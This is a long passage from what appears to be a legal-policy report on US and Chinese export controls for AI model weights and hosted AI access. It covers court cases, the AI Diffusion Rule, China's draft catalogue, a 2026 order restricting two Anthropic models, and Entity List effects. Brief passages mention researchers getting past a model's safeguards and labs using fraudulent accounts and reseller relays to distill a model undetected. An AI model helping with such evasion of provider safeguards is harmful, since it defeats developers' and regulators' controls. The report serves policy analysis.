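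Neither case produced a final ruling on the licensing rules. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its Bernstein opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules to let people publish encryption source code as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court to consider the new rules. Under the current section 734.7, published encryption software stays under the EAR unless the corresponding source code meets conditions in another section. Since 2021, those conditions have required notice only for non-standard cryptography.

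Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than Bernstein's program did. He wrote his code for other people to read, whereas weights are produced by training and nobody can read them. The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to source code and did not decide whether object code, the version that only a machine can use, is also protected. Weights are closer to object code. But researchers do learn from published weights, as CrowdStrike did from DeepSeek-R1's.

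Even if a court treated weights as speech, the government could still win. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but held that the order targeted its function. A licensing rule for weights would probably have a reasonable chance if it were narrow and included deadlines and a right of appeal, but much less if it resembled the rules Bernstein challenged.

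The exception for guns, which BIS added in 2020, is a closer precedent for weights. It covers files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver, but not written explanations of how a gun works. BIS could draw a similar line between weights and research papers. The exclusion for published information is part of a regulation, so BIS could add a third exception without an act of Congress, although the courts might strike it down.

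Such an exception would do little to limit access to K3. Hugging Face would be exporting a controlled item whenever someone abroad downloaded K3 from an American server, so it would have to block those downloads or get licences. Foreign users could download K3 from ModelScope in China instead, and Americans could keep downloading it as before.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, the first entry on the control list written for model weights. The letter E means that BIS classified weights as technology rather than software.

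The entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same threshold for requiring developers to report their training runs. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, the entry covered only the most advanced closed-weight models and left freely available weights uncontrolled.

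Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce issues interim final rule implementing its framework* describes a direct-product rule that BIS added to control closed weights produced abroad. Under this rule, a model trained in another country could need an American licence because it was trained on advanced American chips. BIS also told cloud providers to treat it as a new warning sign when a customer with a foreign parent company asks for help training a covered model. Giving the finished weights to a foreign company's American subsidiary might not be an export in itself, but the subsidiary could then send them to its parent.

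The exemption for published models also extended to some closed ones. A closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations was exempt if it was less powerful than the most powerful model whose weights were public. The reasoning was that a licence requirement achieves little when a foreign buyer can download something better. This made no practical difference in January 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest well-documented open model at the time, had used about 4 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold remained 10^26. But a developer in any country, including China, could have raised the threshold without US approval by publishing a powerful enough model, which would have loosened the control on American models.

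If BIS had judged power by a broad index like Raschka's, by December 2026 K3.1 Pro would have exempted almost every closed model more than about three months old from export controls. Open models were further behind in cyberattack skills, the area that worried officials most, so some of the exempted models would have been well ahead of any open model in those skills.

None of this took effect, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS had given exporters until 15 May, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule. The administration objected mainly to the red tape for American companies and the ranking of friendly countries into tiers, neither of which had much to do with open weights. The government did control a particular model in June 2026, but it acted against a single developer, Anthropic,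 over weights that the company kept private.

### What 10^26 operations would cover in 2026

The threshold would have missed much of the current frontier even if the rule had survived. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Anthropic could have sent the weights of those models to a foreign data centre without a licence under ECCN 4E091.

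Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. Each year, a fixed computing threshold therefore covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover. He also wrote that public estimates of how much computing Claude models had used were typically too high. A regulator would have to rely on the developer's own figures to know whether a model needed a licence.

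K3 would probably have been below the threshold too. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter for each token of text. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, Moonshot would have needed roughly 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about ten times as many as it used for Kimi K2 in 2025. The rule of thumb leaves out later training by trial and error, which can add a good deal, but the gap is wide. The control would probably not have applied to K3 even during the eleven days when Moonshot kept the weights private.

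### China's draft controls

The Chinese government began discussing limits on Chinese models in the summer of 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June, led by the Ministry of Commerce, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Some of the more alarming details in circulation came from a roundtable of legal scholars and had no official standing.

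Public statements gave little guidance on whether the releases would continue. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July that countries should encourage open source, and many observers took this as a promise that they would. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi's next point called for AI to stay secure and controllable, and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

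The draft followed on 16 October, when China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry jointly proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article for a Guangzhou magazine, reports that large models become restricted if they are trained with at least 10^26 operations, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable models in the world. BIS used the same computing threshold. The size and ranking tests would cover models that reach the frontier with less computing, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. K3 meets the size threshold. One weakness of the ranking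 test is that a model can drop out of the top ten within months as others overtake it.

Other entries depend on data and use. They prohibit exporting a model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", whatever its size, and restrict exporting one trained on "important data". They also prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict exporting technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI.

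A model that meets one of these tests can still go abroad in several ways. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson explained that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing the model on a customer's machines abroad therefore counts as an export, but answering questions through an API doesn't. Publishing a new model as open source also counts as an export, but the developer gets an automatic licence, which the spokesperson said is issued more or less as soon as the company reports the export.

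The table sets the draft beside the American rule of 2025, for a model above the relevant threshold.

| How the model reaches a foreign user | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through an API | No licence for the weights | Not covered |
| Unpublished weights on the developer's own servers abroad | Licence or an exception, with security conditions | Automatic licence where the risk is controllable |
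| Unpublished weights on a foreign customer's machines | Licence, with exceptions for close allies | Ordinary licence |
| First publication of the weights | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Not covered | Not covered |

The American and Chinese governments treat already published weights the same way, but only the Chinese scheme would require a developer to report a release. Chinese officials would normally approve the release at once.

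Since the day of the announcement, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must also register exports that they had begun but not finished. These temporary requirements last until the final catalogue takes effect. The foreign-control case resembles that of Manus, an AI-agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April, and 荣 says the affair sped up the new controls.

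Developers must name the recipient and the country of destination on the registration form. A developer that posts weights on Hugging Face cannot usefully provide either. DeepSeek and MiniMax still registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from a social media account that is affiliated with state television and had an obvious interest in calming foreign customers. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) observes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the approval changed less than it might seem. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the registration duty began, so the duty evidently did not stop the release of the most capable open-weight model so far.

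### Asking permission before the first release

The draft would allow China to refuse some releases. The automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies, and no licence exists for prohibited ones, so a developer could not lawfully publish a model trained on core data. The entries on cyber tools are harder to apply. Officials might apply the ban on technology for generating malicious code to general-purpose models such as GLM-5.3, which wrote the working attacks on Firefox, or only to tools built for that purpose. If they took the broader view, Zhipu might have to keep its next model private.

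China has used stronger rules for rare earths, a group of metals important in electronics and weapons. In October 2025 its commerce ministry placed controls on technology for mining and processing them (商务部, 2025). The controls exempted technology already in the public domain, but anyone who disclosed controlled technology to the public for the first time without a licence faced penalties under the export control law. A month later the ministry suspended the controls for a year as part of a truce with Washington. Penalising first disclosure is a simple way to stop people from escaping a control by publishing, but for AI the ministry proposed an automatic licence instead.

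American officials have less room to act. For decades, published technology has fallen outside the scope of the EAR, even if the government wanted to review it first. An official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes the case of a scientist whose Energy Department grant requires clearance before publication. Presenting the work was still not subject to the EAR, although the scientist could face penalties under other laws for violating the grant's terms. The government can therefore offer money or computing time in exchange for a right of review. A developer that wants neither can decline, and the leading laboratories do not depend on federal grants.

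The government could try to compel review by law. Probably the best-known attempt to stop the publication of technical information is *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge granted a temporary order, but six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The order relied on a law specific to nuclear secrets, and nothing equivalent exists for AI. Weights would be easier to protect than the bomb article in one respect, since nobody can work out 2.8 trillion numbers from published material. But a developer in another country can train a comparable model, and an American licensing rule would not control when that developer released it.

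Timing is the main advantage of review before release. The British and American testers who assessed K3 finished four days before Moonshot posted the weights. If they had found something alarming, they could have asked Moonshot to wait, but they could not have forced it to. Under China's draft, Chinese officials would at least hear of such a release in advance.

### Whether the exemption rewards publishing

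An exemption for published weights makes publishing the easiest way to send a model abroad. If the Diffusion Rule had taken effect, an American developer would have needed a licence to send a bank in Brazil a copy of a large closed model to run on the bank's own computers. But the developer could have posted the weights online without a licence, where anyone, including the Chinese army, could download them. BIS accepted this because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

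How much the Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights would encourage a developer to publish depends on how the developer earns money. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models through APIs, which doesn't require exporting weights. If they published their best models, other companies could sell the same service at a lower price, and avoiding a licence application would hardly make up for that. Nvidia gives up less by publishing because it profits when people run almost any model on its chips. So does a developer like Moonshot, which cannot serve everyone who wants to subscribe. The rule ended before anyone could observe whether such companies would publish more because of it.

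China's draft creates a similar incentive for fewer companies. Chinese developers can keep selling API access without a licence and can get an automatic licence to run a restricted model on their own cloud servers overseas. They need an ordinary licence mainly when someone else abroad runs unpublished weights. Many foreign customers want this arrangement because they don't want their data on a Chinese company's machines.

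荣 notes that the exclusion for public technology does not apply to Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion parameters, because Baidu has not published its weights. Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install the model for a bank in Singapore. The same bank can already download Moonshot's K3 from Hugging Face, and the draft would not require Moonshot to do anything about the download.

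## Can access to a hosted model be cut off by nationality or by firm?

A developer that keeps its weights private can cut off any customer it can identify, because the customer has no copy of the model to run. The hard part is identifying customers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for Americans as well.

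### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein reports the claim by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and said other public models could do the same things.

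Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it had to obtain a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any country, or to any foreign person "wherever located" (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg report carried by News Times, 2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

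The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, whereas BIS usually creates licence requirements by publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific buyers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world.

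The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he cited. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

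Neither ground fits a worldwide ban on foreigners very well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for extending that concern to every foreigner regardless of country. On the interim controls, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires. In the same letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained in unrestricted use. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the finding, later reported that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. If Anthropic was right, the order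 did little to keep those particular results away from foreigners.

For export purposes, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A British engineer on an American work visa is a foreign person, while a Chinese citizen with a green card isn't. An email address, credit card or internet address can't establish whether a user is a foreign person. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and because the order took effect immediately, it disabled both models for all customers that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

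On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, in which he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, as well as to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted. For Mythos 5, Lutnick had in practice replaced a rule about nationality with a list of approved firms. This was workable because Anthropic no longer needed to know, for example, which passports a listed power company's analysts held.

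Four days later he lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or if circumstances changed. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, without any licence requirement.

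### Whether an answer is an export

The sentence Bloomberg quoted restricts exports of the two models and does not mention prompts or answers. A customer of Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, while the model stays on the server. Lawyers disagree about whether this counts as an export, and the arguments depend on who the user is and where they are.

The government's case was strongest as it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. An export normally leaves the country, but under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says an employee's access to the model's weights is probably a release of technology, because anyone with the weights has the working model.

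A French student using Fable 5 in Boston is a harder case because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "release" narrowly. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. In the 2016 rule that adopted this definition, BIS explained that a brief look at an item does not necessarily reveal how to make it, and that merely potential access is not a release. The student could ask the model thousands of questions without seeing its weights.

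If the student goes home to Paris, the government no longer needs the deemed-export rule, because anything Anthropic sends there leaves the country. But Anthropic sends only the model's answers, and the weights stay on the server. BIS had considered comparable services in three advisory opinions and sided with the provider each time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that the EAR did not cover renting out computing power over the internet, because the provider was not sending the customer any software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. In 2011 the bureau was asked about foreign network administrators at a cloud company who might see customers' controlled files. Export Law Blog quotes its answer that the company made no deemed export when an administrator monitored the files, because it was not their exporter. That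 reasoning would not have helped Anthropic with its own staff, because the weights belong to Anthropic, not to a customer.

The facts of the 2009 opinion also differ from those of Fable 5. The company that requested the opinion had said it could not see which programs its customers ran, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) deals with a closer case, in which foreign customers used a provider's software on an American server without downloading it. The bureau found that this was not an export of software, even if the customer was a foreign government using certain restricted encryption software.

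Companies have relied heavily on these opinions, and Mayer Brown notes that all three are still on the BIS website. But the bureau wrote them for particular companies, and in 2009 it warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) observed that the regulations did not directly address cloud computing. An agency may change how it interprets its rules, though courts generally expect it to give reasons.

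The government could argue that a foreign laboratory with enough of Fable 5's answers has in effect received some of the model's technology, because it could use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay responds by comparing the answers to machine-readable object code. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but the deemed-export rule covers only source code and technology, not object code. The essay argues that if the chance of reverse engineering does not make object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make an answer one.

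This works well for the student in Boston but less well once she is in Paris, because sending object code abroad is still an ordinary export. The distillation argument has a more basic weakness. A laboratory needs a very large number of answers to train a model, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a foreigner who asked Fable 5 for one recipe. A limit on bulk use would have addressed distillation more directly.

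A December 2024 BIS rule may give the government a better legal basis for restricting access. It requires the same authorisation for a software key that lets a customer use a program as for the program itself. An API key, the code that identifies a customer's account with each request, similarly lets a customer use a hosted model. But the rule seems to have been written for software that customers already hold, and applying it to API keys would be hard to reconcile with the 2014 opinion.

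Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that a model's answers may themselves be technology, which avoids the question of whether the user receives the model. The 2018 act defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An engineer who emails a foreign colleague instructions for building a controlled device exports technology, and it is not obvious why the same instructions should be exempt because a model wrote them. In its 2014 opinion, the bureau left room for this view by saying that using cloud software might involve an export of technology even though no software was exported.

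The theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. The government would have to say which controlled items the answers help someone make or use, and according to Mayer Brown, the letter named none. Most answers, such as a translated menu or a corrected spreadsheet, would not qualify. Harvard Law Review's essay says that an answer Fable 5 has not yet generated counts as potential access at most. Rozenshtein himself thinks the government could defend a blanket ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

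The Treasury's Russia sanctions already forbid Americans to provide certain cloud-based services, but its authority may not extend to hosted models. The sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably fall under that protection.

### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

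Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to set the order aside and saying it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control act, and that the model and its output were protected informational materials.

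The case might have settled whether a model's answer is an export. But the export control act exempts the department's decisions from the statute usually used to challenge federal agencies, so Legion would first have had to show that the order was unconstitutional or plainly outside the law. No court decided either question. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said that any company building on American AI still faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption.

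Congress could answer the question by statute. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby's page on the bill. The bill would give the Commerce Department power over "remote access" as well as exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item that is under American export jurisdiction and in a different place from the user. The commerce secretary would first have to find that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

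The bill would make an order like Lutnick's much easier to defend. The government would not have to show that a user received any technology, and the user could be in Paris or Boston, as long as the server was somewhere else. The definition also includes negligent access, so a provider that was careless about its customers could be liable, though prosecutors would still have to prove the same guilty state of mind for a criminal conviction. The bill would probably not cover a foreigner's use of K3 on an American server, because published weights fall outside export controls.

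In August 2026, PolicySoup listed the *Remote Access Security Act* as still in the Senate Banking Committee. The Commerce Department has since issued a separate rule on remote access to chips.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. That is reasonable, but courts usually give a bill that has not become law little weight when interpreting an older law, and some members may have wanted only to remove doubt. The department's own opinions are stronger evidence because they show how it read its rules for years before it had a reason to want a different reading.

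### Excluding customers by who owns them

A developer can turn customers away under its own terms, without an export control. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still buy it through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic does not sell. This includes organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

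These terms and the June order exclude different people. A Chinese citizen who works for a French bank in Paris may use Claude under the ownership terms, but the June order barred her because she was a foreign person. The order did not bar an American citizen who works for a Delaware subsidiary of Alibaba. Neither he nor the subsidiary is a foreign person, because the EAR classify companies by where they are incorporated. But Anthropic's terms exclude the subsidiary because of its parent.

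Ownership can be difficult to trace. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in London. The group's indirect stake in the London firm is only 36% (60% of 60%), but it controls the holding company, which controls the firm. The firm therefore probably falls under the broader part of Anthropic's terms, which concerns control. Anthropic would have to know about both stakes to assess ownership or control. Private companies in many countries don't publish their shareholders, so the developer often has to rely on what the customer declares.

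An ownership rule also misses firms that depend on China in other ways. A company in Singapore with no Chinese shareholders can still have a Chinese laboratory as its only client.

### What the provider must know, and how resale defeats it

Each way of restricting access requires the provider to know something different about its customers.

| Rule based on | What the provider must know | What it can check | How a reseller gets round it |
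|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the request comes from | Internet address, billing country | Sends requests from a server in a permitted country |
| Nationality | Citizenship and residence status of each user | Identity documents, employers' records | Has a permitted person open the account |
| Ownership | Who owns or controls the customer | Company registers, the customer's own declaration | Buys through a firm with unrelated owners |
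| Approved list | Whether the customer is on the list | Contracts and account records | Needs an approved customer to pass answers on |

Nationality is the most demanding of these because it concerns individual people, many of whom have no account with the developer. A programmer who uses Claude inside the coding tool Cursor, for example, is a customer of Cursor, which is in turn a customer of Anthropic. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep their own customer records. To obey the June order without shutting everyone out, Anthropic would have needed each of these companies to check its users' nationality and to get assurance that any business building on its service had done the same. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider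 whether they needed internal controls to check nationality. Since 2009, cloud companies had relied on official advice that they did not have to ask about users' nationality.

The government could require less certainty about users' nationality. For downloads of some encryption software, BIS accepts a system that blocks the internet addresses of foreign government bodies and makes each recipient confirm that the software is not for government use. A developer could build a similar system for nationality in days by asking users to declare their status before they start. This would turn away foreigners who answered honestly, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence officer who was willing to lie.

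Resale is a problem even for a provider that checks its customers carefully. A relay platform opens accounts with a foreign provider, often using borrowed or invented identities. Its own customers send their requests to the platform's web address, and it forwards them to the provider and returns the answers. If an engineer in Shenzhen sends a question this way, the provider sees only an account in good standing and a server in, say, Singapore. It can't tell where she is, which passport she holds or who owns her employer.

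Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers, which made the laboratories' requests harder to notice. Anthropic found these accounts from patterns of use, such as many accounts sending similar prompts on a schedule. Closing the accounts does not recover the answers already given, and the reseller can open new ones.

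American export regulations place some of the blame on the reseller. Under the 2016 rule, the person who uses a password to obtain controlled technology is responsible for its release, rather than the company that stored it. A provider that ignores warning signs has less protection, because the regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Neither rule does much to deter a relay operator in China, who has little reason to fear American prosecution.

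The Chinese authorities can reach that operator, and in August 2026 they acted against domestic relay platforms that resell foreign models. Their concerns differ from Anthropic's. Since 2023 China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow its content rules, and many must also register their services with regulators. A relay that offers Claude in Shenzhen lets users get around those rules. It also sends their prompts abroad, and those prompts may include a Chinese company's source code.

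China's action could therefore enforce Anthropic's terms more effectively than Anthropic can, at least against relays that sell to the public. These relays have to advertise and collect payments inside China, which makes them fairly easy to find. A laboratory that runs a relay only for its own engineers does neither, and officials who want Chinese models to catch up with American ones may not look hard for that relay.

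## What would blacklisting a foreign developer do to its published models?

An Entity List designation would leave Americans free to download, run and even pay for a developer's models, because the list restricts exports to a company, not downloads from it. Axios, citing a source close to the administration, overstated the effect of the 2025 proposals when it wrote that listing several Chinese AI labs "would effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". Blocking sanctions, which Bessent threatened alongside a listing, would go much further. They would end payments to the developer and might also affect use of the models themselves, though a court could rule against the government on that point.

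### What an Entity List designation forbids

Section 744.16 of BIS's export regulations (the EAR) requires a licence to "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" the items named in a listed company's entry when that company is a party to the transaction. The company counts as a party if it is the purchaser, the end-user or a consignee who receives the item on its way, but not if it only supplies the item. Under *Part 736* of the regulations, a person needs a licence only if a rule affirmatively requires one, and no rule requires one for importing from a listed company.

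BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, confirms that an American company may deal with a listed one but advises caution. According to BIS's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020), Americans could import Huawei phones and pay Huawei for them, but they needed a licence to send a broken phone back to Huawei for repair. The same reasoning gives the following results for an open-weight model.

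| What an American company does | Licence needed if the developer is listed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads published weights | No | It sends nothing to the developer |
| Pays the developer a licence fee | No | The list does not restrict payments |
| Emails the developer private code or technical advice | Yes | This exports unpublished software or technology |
| Publishes code that the developer then uses | No | Published code is outside the EAR |
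| Shares usage logs | Usually no | Token counts are not technology, but a log may contain a customer's code |
| Sends prompts to the developer's own API | Depends on the prompt | A request for a recipe exports no technology, but unpublished source code is software |

Suppose the company in Ohio finds a bug in how one of Zhipu's GLM models handles long documents, and writes a fix. It can post the fix on a public website for Zhipu to use, but it needs a licence to email it to Zhipu privately, even if the code is so ordinary that anyone could normally send it to Beijing without one. Zhipu's entry covers every item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it will nearly always refuse.

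As the last row of the table implies, a programmer who pastes her employer's source code into Zhipu's own service is sending unpublished software to a listed company, but she avoids this if she uses the same model on an American host. The listing therefore gives American users a reason to move from the developer's API to a downloaded copy, but doesn't cut them off from the model.

One BIS rule, General Prohibition Ten, can affect imports. It forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item subject to the EAR if they know it was exported illegally. BIS therefore warns companies buying American-made goods from a listed firm to check how the firm got them. In May 2025 it told companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking this rule, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology it had no licence for. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of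 obtaining restricted chips, so BIS could conceivably issue a similar warning about Moonshot's models. That warning would have a weak basis, because the prohibition would apply to smuggled chips but not to K3's published weights, which are outside the EAR however Moonshot trained them.

Axios' source may have meant "effectively" to include companies that stop using a model out of caution. BIS encourages this caution by treating any transaction with a listed firm as a warning sign. If Moonshot were listed, a bank's compliance department might well decide that K3 was not worth the trouble. Zhipu's listing provides some evidence of how many companies react this way.

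### Zhipu since January 2025

BIS added Zhipu and nine related companies to the list on 16 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The reason given in the rule (Federal Register, 2025) is that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The rule does not mention published models. The committee that made the decision includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

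Zhipu played down the effect of the listing, saying that it had all the core technology it needed to develop models and that the decision "lacked factual basis", according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. A company in its position would say this whether or not it was true. But earlier export bans already kept the most advanced Nvidia chips from Zhipu, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral (2025). The listing mainly added restrictions on less sensitive items, such as ordinary American software, equipment and unpublished technical help.

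The listing did not stop Zhipu from publishing. In July 2025 it released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence. By June 2026, Zhipu was closing the gap with leading American companies in models for cybersecurity, according to *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026). The weights of GLM-5.3 were public by 22 October, 21 months after the listing (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). Zhipu might have done even better without the listing, but nobody can observe that, and the listing's effects would be hard to separate from those of the chip bans.

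American companies also kept using GLM. Cursor, Windsurf and Hugging Face all used Zhipu's models, and Cerebras, an American chip company, was running GLM-4.6 for paying customers by late 2025. Even CAISI, which is part of the department that keeps the Entity List, ran GLM-5.2 for its tests. None of them needed a licence to download or run the weights. Some companies may have avoided GLM because of the listing, but if so, this had no obvious effect on the model's spread.

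Listing DeepSeek would probably have had the same effect as listing Zhipu. Americans could have kept their copies of DeepSeek's models and downloaded the next one. The grounds would also have been similar, since according to Stan, a senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations.

### Huawei, Linux and shared projects

Downloading a finished model involves no contact with its developer, but much of the work around open models is collaborative. For example, programmers at American companies and Chinese laboratories both contribute to the software that runs these models efficiently. Huawei's experience is the best guide to how blacklisting affects such collaboration.

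After BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, Google cut it off from the Play Store and from the parts of Android that Google builds itself. Global Trade Magazine notes that the cutoff did not cover Android's open-source code. Huawei could keep making phones with that code, although phones without Google's apps were hard to sell in Europe. Huawei also remained a large contributor to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's servers. It made more changes to version 5.10, released in December 2020, than any other company. Linux developers post and discuss their changes in public, so an American who reviews a Huawei engineer's work there is publishing the comments.

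Technical standards caused more trouble, because engineers settle them partly in meetings and unpublished drafts. In May 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in New York, barred Huawei employees from reviewing and editing its papers. It lifted the ban within days, after consulting the Commerce Department. IEEE then told the staff of listed companies that they could join technical groups if any interested party could attend the meetings and take notes.

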